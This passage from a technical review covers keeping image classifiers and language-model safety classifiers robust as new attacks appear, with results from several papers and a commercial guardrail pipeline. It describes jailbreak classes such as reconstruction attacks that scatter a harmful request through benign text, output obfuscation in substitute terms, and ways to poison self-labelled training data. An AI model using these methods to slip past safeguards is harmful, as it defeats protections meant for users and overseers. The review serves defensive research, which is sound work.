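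Each update took about 2.3 hours this way, however many attacks the defender knew. After the last update, union accuracy was 29.44%, compared with 36.02% for training on the worst case and 2.49% for training on the newest attack alone. A weakness of the rule is that an attack the model can't learn to resist keeps its high error and so keeps taking up batches. The rule also doesn't account for how much harm each attack does, so a team might multiply each error by a severity weight.

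### A penalty on movement in the logits

Regularised continual robust training adds a penalty to both the initial training and the updates. The penalty concerns the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class before it picks the highest. Write C(x) for all the versions of image x that an attack permits, and h(x) for the logits. The penalty is

R(h) = average over training images x of the maximum, over all x′ in C(x), of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂.

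The penalty R(h), the adversarial ℓ2 regularisation mentioned earlier, is the furthest a permitted change can move an image's logits from their values for the unaltered image, averaged over the images. The developer minimises the usual loss under attack plus λ·R(h), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. During an update, the penalty uses the same attack as the batch. If both penalties use logits, R(h) always lies between half the variation penalty and the whole of it.

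The reason for the penalty is a theorem about the gap between two attacks. Let L₁ and L₂ be the model's average losses under attacks 1 and 2, with L₁ the larger. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the furthest that each attack can move the logits of image x. For n images drawn independently, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

L₁(h) − L₂(h) ≤ M₁ · (average over the n images of d₁(x) + d₂(x)) + D,

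D = M₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / (2n)).

M₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits move, and M₂ is the largest value the loss can take. D allows for the developer measuring the distances on a sample of images. If M₂ is 1 and ρ is 0.05, D is about 0.14 for 100 images and 0.014 for 10,000, so it hardly matters with a large test set.

The proof starts with a single image, for which the two losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the two sets of attacked logits. That distance is at most d₁ + d₂, because a path through the unaltered logits can't be shorter than the direct one. Averaging over the images gives the main term, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample average, gives D.

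Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0). Attack 1 can move them at most to (3, 2, 0), a distance of 1.41, and the answer stays the same. Attack 2 can move them at most to (2, 3, 1), a distance of 3, which changes the answer to the second class. The theorem limits the difference in loss to 4.41 × M₁, but the two attacked outputs are only 1.73 apart, so the limit can be quite loose.

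The theorem motivates the penalty because the developer can measure and reduce d₁. A smaller d₁ lowers the limit on the gap between attack 1 and any other attack, including undiscovered ones. Unlike the 2022 theorem behind variation regularisation, this one doesn't require one attack to permit everything the other does. A corollary puts the same limit on the gap between the loss on unaltered images and the union loss under both attacks.

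But the theorem's guarantee is limited. The developer can't measure d₂ for an undiscovered attack, and it may be large however small d₁ is. A small gap may also mean that the model does badly under both attacks. For example, a classifier that gave every image the same logits would have no gap but would be useless. The theorem also compares two attacks on a single model, whereas forgetting is a difference between the model before and after an update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover that comparison. Finally, the theorem doesn't limit accuracy directly, because no finite M₁ exists for an error count, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the answer changes.

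As a check, the researchers tracked a classifier while they fine-tuned it on displacement attacks. The logit distances and the gap between union loss and ordinary loss rose together, even with the penalty. Both losses fell during training with the penalty, but the union loss rose without it.

### What the penalty achieved

The next table gives union accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the known attacks after each update. The classifiers with the penalty were trained with it from the start.

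| Attack used in updates | Two known attacks | Three known | Four known | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 3.11 |
| Newest, with penalty | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 4.24 |
| In proportion to error | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
| In proportion to error, with penalty | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 3.35 |
| Worst case | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 8.45 |

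The penalty reduced forgetting but was not a substitute for replay, as the result for the newest attack alone shows. Combined with sampling in proportion to error, it came close to worst-case training in less than half the time. This combination's average accuracy of 58.85% was higher than that of any method of training from scratch, although the best of those methods still had higher union accuracy. The whole sequence took 26.86 hours, but 17.17 of these were initial training, which a developer can do before release.

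The imaginary company in the first section requires 50% union accuracy in normal times and 20% during a grace period. After the first new attack, the classifier with the penalty and proportional sampling would have met both requirements, with at least 31.27% on the day of discovery and 55.83% a few hours later. With three known attacks, none of the methods reached 50%, and training from scratch reached at most 35.46%. The company allows 14 days for each repair and each repair takes less than one, so more time would not help. It would have to accept a looser δ_known.

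The first update also weakened the classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, which it had never trained on. Training on displacement lowered its accuracy against them from 34.00% to 15.36%. Nobody was measuring this accuracy, because the ℓ∞ attack wasn't yet in K(t). When the company then learned of the attack, the classifier's accuracy would have been below even the 20% allowed in a grace period. If the company had never updated the model, it would have been at least 31.27%.

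The initial penalty still raised union accuracy over all four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27% before the classifier had trained on the last three, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by less than two percentage points. Against a wider set of 12 attacks, a weaker penalty raised union accuracy from 0.10% to only 5.94%.

The results were less encouraging when the researchers repeated the experiment on two other datasets. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories, the penalty raised the final union accuracy from 36.31% to 42.62%, but training from scratch on the worst case reached 55.31%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures, the penalty generally brought no improvement. Its benefit also depended on the order of attacks. When the CIFAR-10 sequence began with ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2, the penalty added only one point to the final union accuracy, which was 38.24%,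 while worst-case updates without it reached 41.48%.

The researchers also tested 144 pairs of old and new attacks on ImageNette, using the penalty only in the update. It improved union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.66 points. A version that needs less computation measures how far random noise moves the logits. It helped in initial training but made results worse for many pairs in updates.

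The choice between fine-tuning and training from scratch therefore depends partly on timing. On ImageNette, fine-tuning took about half an hour and the best training from scratch took 14.6 hours. A company with a 14-day grace period could release the fine-tuned model the same day and replace it later in the week with the better model trained from scratch. For a very large network, where training from scratch is far more expensive, fine-tuning may be the only practical repair.

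### Adapting a separate defence model from a few examples

These methods assume that the defender can generate as many examples of the new attack as it likes. A defender that has only found attacked images in its traffic may have very few. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (CAD; Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs ten correctly labelled examples per class. It leaves the deployed classifier unchanged and adapts a second network, the defence model, beside it.

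The developer first trains the defence model thoroughly on one known attack, then freezes the part that computes features. For each new attack, the developer adds a set of outputs to the final layer, one for each class, and keeps the existing outputs. In a ten-class problem where "cat" is class 3, a cat altered by the second new attack has the label 3 + 10 × 2 = 23. To recover the class, the system divides the winning label by 10 and keeps the remainder, which is 3.

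With only ten examples per class, the model could memorise them instead of learning the attack. To prevent this, the initial training squeezes the known classes into a smaller part of the feature space, which leaves room for future ones. The defender also stores the average feature list for each class and attack, called a prototype, and replays these instead of old images. A third, small network estimates whether an incoming image has been attacked and sets the weight given to each of the two classifiers.

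The small network benefits ordinary users by keeping accuracy high on unaltered images. In a test on CIFAR-10, removing it lowered that accuracy from 95.8% to 55.9%. On ImageNet-100, a set of full-size photographs in 100 categories, the defended classifier was 88.1% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 89.8% for the undefended one, and between 81.9% and 83.7% accurate under nine ℓ∞ attacks.

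The nine ℓ∞ attacks are mostly variants of one another, so a test on CIFAR-10 with more varied attacks gives better evidence about new attack classes. In that test, average accuracy over all the attacks so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% after eight updates. A version with unlimited examples and memory, and a separate defence model for each attack, finished at 95.2%. The decline was therefore caused mainly by the shortage of examples and memory rather than the variety of attacks.

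A more serious limitation is that the attacker in these tests knows the original classifier's design and training data but nothing about the defence. A real attacker can send images to the defended system and adjust them until they work. Such an attacker might target the small network to make the system rely on the undefended classifier, which gets almost every attacked image wrong. The high accuracy figures don't cover this kind of adaptive attack.

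The developer must also decide in advance how many future attacks to leave room for. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a problem, because the defence eventually stops needing updates. After about 30 updates on simulated attacks, accuracy on four unfamiliar attacks levelled off at about 89%. But all four were ℓ∞ attacks, like the one used in initial training, so the result doesn't show that the defence would work against a new class of attack.

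### Keeping no old attack data

Sometimes a defender can't replay old attacks. The examples may have come from users' private images, or a supplier may have trained the original model and not shared the data. Zhou and Hua's method, AIR, uses the old model as a substitute for the missing data. The developer adds noise to the new attacked images, rotates and crops them, and blends pairs of them together. The developer then trains the updated model to resist the new attack while giving nearly the same outputs as the old model on these altered images.

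After training on PGD and then FGSM, the CIFAR-10 classifier was still 43.00% accurate under PGD, slightly better than with joint training on both. Its accuracy under FGSM was 52.26%, lower than the 60.24% from plain fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, AIR raised accuracy under the old attack only from 20.89% to 23.40%, though joint training did no better. Since FGSM and PGD search for the same kind of change, the altered images probably resemble the missing ones closely. They might be a poor substitute if the new attack displaced parts of the picture and the old one changed its colours.

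*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) describes DDeR, a system that adds several small "experts" to a large pre-trained image model, which stays fixed. DDeR tries to avoid forgetting by giving each new attack its own router, which selects the experts to use. Another network selects the router for each incoming image. To train this network without old images, the developer stores the average and spread of each attack's features and draws artificial examples from them. The attacks still share the experts, so each update averages the experts' old and new settings.

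In a test on ImageNet-1K, which has full-size photographs in 1,000 categories, DDeR faced five attacks in sequence. Its final accuracy was between 67.38% and 69.79% under the attacks and 70.34% on unaltered images. An earlier method that stores old examples reached at most 59.41% under attack and trained 83 million parameters, compared with 58,000 for DDeR.

If an attack lowers accuracy by three points or less, the defence may be excellent or the attack may be badly aimed. The main tests don't include an attacker who tries to make the system choose the wrong router. In a harder test with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, accuracy fell to 38.21% under ℓ1, which limits the total change across all pixels. The paper gives the same figure for union accuracy, and the two measures match to two decimal places for all seven methods compared. This would require every image classified correctly under ℓ1 to be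 classified correctly under the other two attacks, so it is safer to read the union figures as upper limits.

### Few examples, large images and text

In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most of the same team studied the two shortages together, updating a classifier from a small number of attacked images at each stage. They replaced the single average and spread with a mixture of several, which describes the old features more closely. They also added one loss that pushes unaltered images away from the boundaries between classes and another that balances training across attacks.

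The *Supplementary Materials for "Robustness Under Data Scarcity"* (2026) report a sequence of ten attacks on ImageNet-1K with ten examples per class. Final accuracy was between 24.91% and 28.33% under the attacks, and 50.26% on unaltered images. That was better than all six competing methods, but the defence was still weak, since the classifier got about three in four attacked images wrong. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work.

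Some of the other figures need checking before anyone relies on them. One table gives results for the new method against PGD at two strengths. Its five results are the same as those for DDeR in the 2025 paper, except that the four attack results are in reverse order. As printed, the stronger attack does less damage than the weaker one. Two different methods are unlikely to give the same results to two decimal places, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong.

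For language models, the supply of new attacks is a bigger obstacle. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) train an attacking model and a defending model in alternating rounds, and start the attacker off with ideas that GPT-4o extracted from research papers on jailbreaks. After one round, the attacker succeeded in 73% of attempts against one defended model, and its attacks also worked 57% of the time against a model with latent adversarial training. In the sequential test of AdaptiveGuard described earlier, Yang and colleagues found an average detection rate of 98% even when they stopped each update early, but they didn't measure forgetting.

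## Updating the safety classifiers around a language model

When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, it usually changes the safety classifier first and the language model later, if at all, mainly because the classifier is faster to retrain. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier can be far smaller. The Chinese security company Sangfor updates one with 1.7 billion parameters, which takes about six hours to train on eight graphics cards.

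Retraining the main model may also fix less than the developer hopes. Before building the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on attacks that had succeeded against it. The resistance it gained didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. A new classifier also leaves the model's answers to permitted requests unchanged, and the developer can withdraw it if it blocks too much. But it adds computation to every request, and anyone who can reach the model without going through the classifier can still exploit the old weakness.

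Developers have four main ways to update a classifier.

| Method | What the developer changes | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a policy | Rules that the classifier reads with each request | A clear description of the harm | Each check is slow, and the classifier may not follow the new rules |
| Rewriting a constitution | Rules from which a language model generates training data | The same description, plus retraining | It can't help if the classifier doesn't see enough of the conversation |
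| Multiplying examples | Training data that imitates the new attack | At least one real example | Protection may not extend beyond that attack class |
| Self-labelling | Recent traffic, labelled by the current classifier | A good first classifier and slow change | The classifier learns from its own mistakes |

### Editing the rules

An ordinary classifier infers its rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a rule means retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that instead take a written policy along with the content to check, and reason about whether the content breaks the policy. The developer can therefore change the defence by editing the policy.

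OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner. The company often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing. To limit this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines in areas such as biology. Safety Reasoner therefore never examines an attack that the small classifiers miss, however well written its policy is. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than a model that reads the policy.

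A classifier may also fail to change its decisions when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested this by pairing each of 265 images with about seven or eight policies, some allowing the image and others prohibiting it. Existing image guardrails performed poorly when the policy changed. The paper's remedy was to train on pairs in which the same image passes under one policy and fails under another. *AdaGuard* (2026) does something similar for AI agents. It changes a permission or threshold in the policy while keeping the agent's actions the same, then changes the actions while keeping the policy the same. A team that edits a policy should therefore test the classifier on examples from both sides of the changed rule to check that its decisions have changed as intended.

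Policy editing works well when people request a new kind of harm in plain words. It is less useful against disguised requests, because adding a rule against a request doesn't help the classifier recognise it in disguise. A rule could ban the disguise itself, but it would also block harmless requests in the same form.

A constitution is also a written list of allowed and forbidden content, but the finished classifier doesn't take it as input. In the method Sharma and colleagues describe, a language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Other programs translate and reword them and add known jailbreak techniques. The developer then trains one classifier on requests and another on answers, using this material and a large set of harmless conversations. If the threat changes, the developer edits the categories and runs the process again, without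 collecting new examples by hand.

The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then wrote a constitution for chemical weapons alone, with a much longer list of allowed content, and trained smaller classifiers on it. The guarded model blocked 95% of the jailbreaks kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though by more for questions about chemistry, and increased computing by 23.7%.

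### When new training data isn't enough

Further testing of these classifiers revealed two kinds of attack that exploited the use of separate classifiers to check requests and responses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call the first "reconstruction attacks". These scatter fragments of a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text, so the request classifier does not flag it. The second kind, "output obfuscation attacks", get the model to answer in substitute terms that can be understood only by reading the request, which the response classifier does not receive.

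The researchers replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. They didn't need to train it specially for this. People trying to break the old system had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Against the new one, they found 2 in 226,000 attempts. The old rate predicts about 4, so the difference could be luck. A later version that also reads both sides of the conversation had 5 in 569,000 attempts, where the old rate predicts about 11, and that difference is less likely to be luck.

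Reading everything made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run, so the later version uses a small classifier to screen all traffic and a larger one to examine the roughly 10% that looks suspicious. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it passes requests on instead of refusing them. Experts working outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues then added probes, which are simple classifiers that use the main model's internal calculations. The resulting system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing.

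Before generating more training data, a team should check whether a person given only the classifier's input could recognise the attack. If not, the team has to include more information in that input.

### Multiplying a few examples

Researchers have repeatedly announced strong defences against jailbreaks that were then broken within hours. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) proposed that developers instead focus on blocking a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. The method depends on "jailbreak proliferation", in which a language model summarises how an observed attack works, then writes similar attacks for many other harmful requests. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.

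To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six families of jailbreak and hid one variant in each family from the defender. In the family that encodes requests, for example, the hidden variant used a different code. They put the same 8-billion-parameter classifier in front of three language models and compared fine-tuning the classifier with four other ways of using the examples. After a single example from each family, fine-tuning cut the success rate of the seen variants by 99.6% and of the unseen ones by 93.6%. Filtering prompts by text patterns also worked well on seen variants, but its effectiveness fell much more than fine-tuning's on unseen ones.

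The generated examples were essential. When the researchers trained the classifier on copies of the one real example instead, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of variant, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated attempts per family. The quality of the language model that wrote the examples mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models improved.

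Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, so the classifier might refuse more harmless prompts from other users. The unseen variants also belonged to the same attack families as the seen ones, so the 93.6% measures protection within those families, not against new ones. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it, and that it may be inadequate by itself when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

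### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

These three methods start when somebody notices a problem, while the fourth runs on a schedule. Piet and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

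The researchers then tried retraining the detector every week. The current detector labelled all the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training set as if every label were correct. They compared this with using labels from people.

| Updates after the first month | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.2% |
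| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Last week's detector could still recognise nearly all of this week's attacks, and training on them prepared it for the next small change.

The attacks were likely to change slowly because of how the data set was built. The researchers created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 prompts on a public website, according to their popularity, and combining them with different harmful requests. Much of each week's traffic therefore repeated prompts from earlier weeks. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it.

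The method needs good initial human labels and frequent retraining. In another test, the detector began with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining on its own labels, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with no retraining. When it kept only the half of the data that it was least sure about, to save computing, it missed slightly more jailbreaks than it would have with no retraining.

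When Piet and colleagues tried self-labelling on two different classes of computer-generated attack, the detector caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. They built a second detector that tests what a prompt does. If an answer appears harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests of different kinds. If the answers show at least five kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak. This detector caught 79% and 51% of the same attacks. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so it is better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to labelling training data automatically.

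### Sangfor's production system

Sangfor combines generated examples with human confirmation in a commercial product. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how the system updated the company's guardrail from April to June 2026. They developed the system and produced the results themselves.

An update starts in one of two ways. If the threat is a new jailbreak technique, Sangfor's security team collects at least 30 examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, and describes how the technique works. If it is a new kind of harm, the first warning usually comes from a customer, such as a bank that notices the guardrail letting through requests for help with gambling. The system also searches traffic for subjects nobody has reported. It gives each conversation x a novelty score:

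s(x) = average over the 10 nearest training examples x′ of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))].

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the conversation, and the cosine is close to 1 when two meanings are similar. The score is 1 minus the average cosine of the ten nearest examples, so an average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1 and an average of 0.6 gives 0.4. The system also scores each training example against the others, and keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It groups these conversations by similarity and sends a group to the security team once the group has 30 members.

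The minimum of 30 can delay the discovery of a rare attack. An attack that appears three times a day would take ten days to reach 30, even if the system flagged every instance.

Once the team confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, roughly half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the models apply the same disguise to harmful and harmless requests from a stored collection. This teaches the guardrail that the disguise alone isn't a sign of harm. The CHASE defender failed to learn the same about fiction. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones. For instance, the system might pair a request for betting advice with a question about how banks detect illegal payments. Checks using rules taken from the security team's description then remove examples with wrong labels.

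To select examples, the system then runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each one. It counts an example as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones. For the label that the guardrail handles better, it adds half the number of hard examples, and for the other label, a quarter.

Before the gambling update, the guardrail let most harmful requests through. The published totals imply 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The rule adds 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740. Ming and colleagues compared this selection method with others on two threats. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

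| Examples used for training | Gambling | Role-play jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original guardrail) | 52.4 | 84.1 |
| All 4,000 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Hard examples, with the two rates for easy ones swapped | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Hard examples, with Sangfor's rates for easy ones | 98.6 | 98.4 |

Dropping the easy examples clearly does harm, but training on Sangfor's selection is hardly more accurate than training on everything. In the gambling test, the guardrail trained on the selection wrongly blocked about six of the 399 harmless requests, and the one trained on the full set blocked about eight. The main benefit is needing 31% to 44% fewer new examples. This reduction accumulates over updates because each one trains a fresh guardrail on the examples kept from all previous rounds.

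After training, the system uses F1 scores to choose its next step. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data. If the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, the guardrail is ready to deploy. In all other cases, the system runs a round of reinforcement learning that penalizes missed attacks more heavily than false positives. People take over after two failures. Two of the six updates studied needed reinforcement learning, which raised the score from 92.7 to 96.7 in one case and from 93.5 to 98.4 in the other.

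The 5-point allowance applies only to the drop from the previous version, so a guardrail could lose 4 points on an old threat in every round and still pass. This didn't happen in these six rounds (see the F1 scores below).

| Threat, in order of update | Original guardrail | After its own update | After all six updates | Best of eight fixed guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
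| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 27.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 |

The tests probably overstate how much the guardrail improved on ordinary traffic, because Sangfor built them largely from requests that the deployed version had got wrong. The final guardrail scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on attacks that were reproduced from three published papers rather than drawn from Sangfor's traffic. AdaptiveGuard, the self-updating classifier described earlier, did nearly as well as Sangfor's on the classical Chinese and role-play jailbreaks but scored only 18.8 on the territorial claims, because it detected nothing unusual in their form.

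The territorial claims also show that what a guardrail blocks depends on who defines harm. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where customers use the guardrail, and one category covers "denial of fundamental state institutions" and incitement of political upheaval. The same process would train a guardrail to block any other subject just as quickly.

An update took 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, and about two of those hours were human work. Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours to retrain the guardrail by hand. Over two months, 15 new threats needed an update, and the system handled 14 without people taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, for which the language models wrote poor examples. The system also can't yet handle attacks that develop over several exchanges. Ming and colleagues have published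 their test sets, but outsiders can't use them to check how many threats arrived in production or how long each repair took.

### How often some attack remains unfixed

Sangfor's figures make it possible to estimate how much difference faster repair makes. Suppose that attacks arrive at random at an average rate λ, and that each takes a time Δt to fix. At any moment, the system has no unfixed attack only if none arrived during the last Δt. For random arrivals, the probability of this is e^(−λΔt). The share of time with at least one unfixed attack is therefore

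1 − e^(−λΔt).

Fifteen threats in 60 days gives a rate of λ = 0.25 per day. Manual repair took Sangfor between a few days and two weeks per threat. With a 10-day repair, λΔt is 2.5 and the system is exposed about 92% of the time. With a 20-hour repair, λΔt is 0.21 and the system is exposed about 19% of the time. To reduce exposure below 5%, Sangfor would have to finish each repair in just under five hours.

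The calculation assumes that attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, that work on each one starts immediately, and that every repair succeeds completely. It also measures time from when the company confirms the threat, so it leaves out any time attackers had already spent using the attack.

| Time in use before confirmation | Exposed with a 10-day repair | Exposed with a 20-hour repair |
|---|---|---|
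| None | 92% | 19% |
| 2 days | 95% | 51% |
| 10 days | 99% | 93% |

Slow approval reduces the advantage of fast repair, just as slow discovery does. Ming and colleagues mention a release review but don't include it in their breakdown of the 16 hours, so customers may wait longer than that for protection.

Assuming that work starts immediately makes the manual process look better than it is. Sangfor's team could handle only three or four threats a month, so about eight of the 15 would still have been waiting after two months, and the backlog would have kept growing. The automated system could handle the threats one at a time without falling behind, though it would then be exposed about 21% of the time instead of 19% if they arrived at random.

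Some attacks can't be fixed on schedule. Until someone fixes the attack in the less common language, for example, the share of time with an attack open is 100%, however quickly the system deals with the others. The formula also gives a trivial attack the same weight as a catastrophic one. Bursts of attacks complicate the measure too, because they leave longer quiet periods but more attacks open at once. A team should therefore record the number and severity of open attacks as well as the share of time.

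### Wrong labels and deliberate poisoning

When a classifier labels its own training data, an attack it misses enters the next training set as a harmless example. Piet and colleagues' detector caught 14% of successful prompts from one computer-generated attack, so self-labelling would mark the other 86% as harmless. Retraining could then make the detector less likely to flag such prompts. The researchers didn't test this, because they kept these attacks out of the retraining data, but it is the likely result when a new class of attack appears suddenly.

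An attacker could also cause the errors deliberately. They could provoke false alarms, as with AdaptiveGuard, or send many harmless requests in an unusual form so that the classifier accepts that form before they use it for an attack. They could also submit false user reports. *LiSA* (2026) describes a way to improve a fixed guardrail from occasional reports without retraining. This helps operators who have too few examples to train on, but each false report matters more when there are few reports.

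Sangfor starts every update with human confirmation, partly to make the system hard to poison. This protects the 30 or so examples and the description on which the rest of the update is based. It doesn't guarantee that the 4,000 generated examples are right, since language models write and check those. Training each version from the original base model adds some protection, because Sangfor can discard a bad update completely and return to the previous version.

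A team that relies on self-labelling can take similar precautions, such as keeping a set of human-labelled examples that the classifier never relabels, limiting how many training examples come from any one account, and having people check a random sample of the prompts labelled harmless. If they checked only the prompts that the classifier was unsure about, they would miss attacks that it confidently labelled harmless.

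## Testing an update before release

A retrained model or classifier can block the new attack and still be worse than the version it replaces. It may have memorised the reported prompts, lost some resistance to an older attack or started refusing ordinary requests. Each fault needs its own test, and running the quickest tests first helps catch a bad update early.

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
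|---|---|
| The reported attack, on the whole deployed system | The repair doesn't work, or someone left it out of the release |
| Variants kept out of training | The update learned the examples but not the attack |
| Every earlier attack class | Training on the new attack weakened an old defence |
| Harmless traffic | The update blocks too much |
| Adaptive attacks on the updated system | Attackers can get round the repair |

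The variants should come from a different source than the training data. If one language model writes both, the update may pass because it has learned that model's writing patterns. At Sangfor, Ming and colleagues drew most of their test examples from real traffic and excluded the 30 or so examples that had started each update.

### The regression suite

To test an update against earlier classes of attack, a team needs a regression suite, a stored collection of past failures that developers rerun after every change. For each class, the suite should hold the reported prompts, a way of generating new ones, and harmless requests in the same form. Part of the suite should stay hidden from the people who train the updates, or its prompts will end up in the training data. The industry consortium MLCommons keeps the attacks in its public benchmark secret partly for this reason (Maple, Yucel and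 colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026).

The benchmark gives each model the same harmful request twice, once plainly worded and once disguised by a known jailbreak technique. Across eight models, disguising the requests raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests. These models may have been robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused anything disguised. The harmless requests in the suite can help a team tell these explanations apart, because a model that refuses anything disguised will refuse those too.

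The team should set a separate threshold for each attack class, since a good average can hide a bad result on one class. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends this to companies that build on a hosted model, which the provider may change without telling them. In the paper's small trial on successive Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed reliable while structured data output got worse.

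A release threshold does not prevent losses on tests it leaves out. Sangfor's limit of a 5-point loss applies to threats from earlier updates, but not to general test sets. After the gambling update, the guardrail's score on one of these sets, OpenAIM, fell from 77.75 to 73.76. It recovered to 76.95 in the next round, but the release rule did not require this.

A large test suite also produces false alarms. If it covers 40 attack classes and each test has a 5% chance of reporting a decline that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, assuming the tests are independent. The team can use fresh prompts to retest any class where the defence appears to have declined. Loosening every threshold instead would cause the team to miss real declines.

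### Inputs that were safe before the update

Even a rising score within one attack class can hide a loss. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a regression of robustness, and count it in "robustness negative flips". For m test images, the rate is

RNF = (number of images where the old model is right on x′ and the new model is wrong on x″) / m.

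Here x′ is the image after an attack on the old model, and x″ is the image after an attack on the new one. An image counts as a flip if the attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. The tester has to rerun the attack on each version, because images saved from an attack on the old model may not reveal the new model's weaknesses.

One study took seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and measured the effect of replacing one with another. Even when the replacement was more robust on average, between about 2% and 6% of the images went from safe to vulnerable. In one case, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net change of 18 images out of 2,000, because 144 vulnerable images became safe and 126 safe ones became vulnerable.

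Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT) tries to prevent such flips. The developer starts from the more robust replacement model, f_rep, and fine-tunes a copy of it, f. For each training image, the developer searches for the permitted change that makes the following quantity largest, then adjusts f to reduce it:

γ·ℓ(f(x′), y) + α·D(f(x′), f_rep(x′)) + β·[old model is right on x′]·D(f(x′), f_old(x′)).

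The function D is half the squared distance between two models' logits, and the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The first term is the usual error under attack, and the second keeps f close to the replacement model everywhere. The expression in square brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false, so the third term pulls f towards the old model only where the old model was right.

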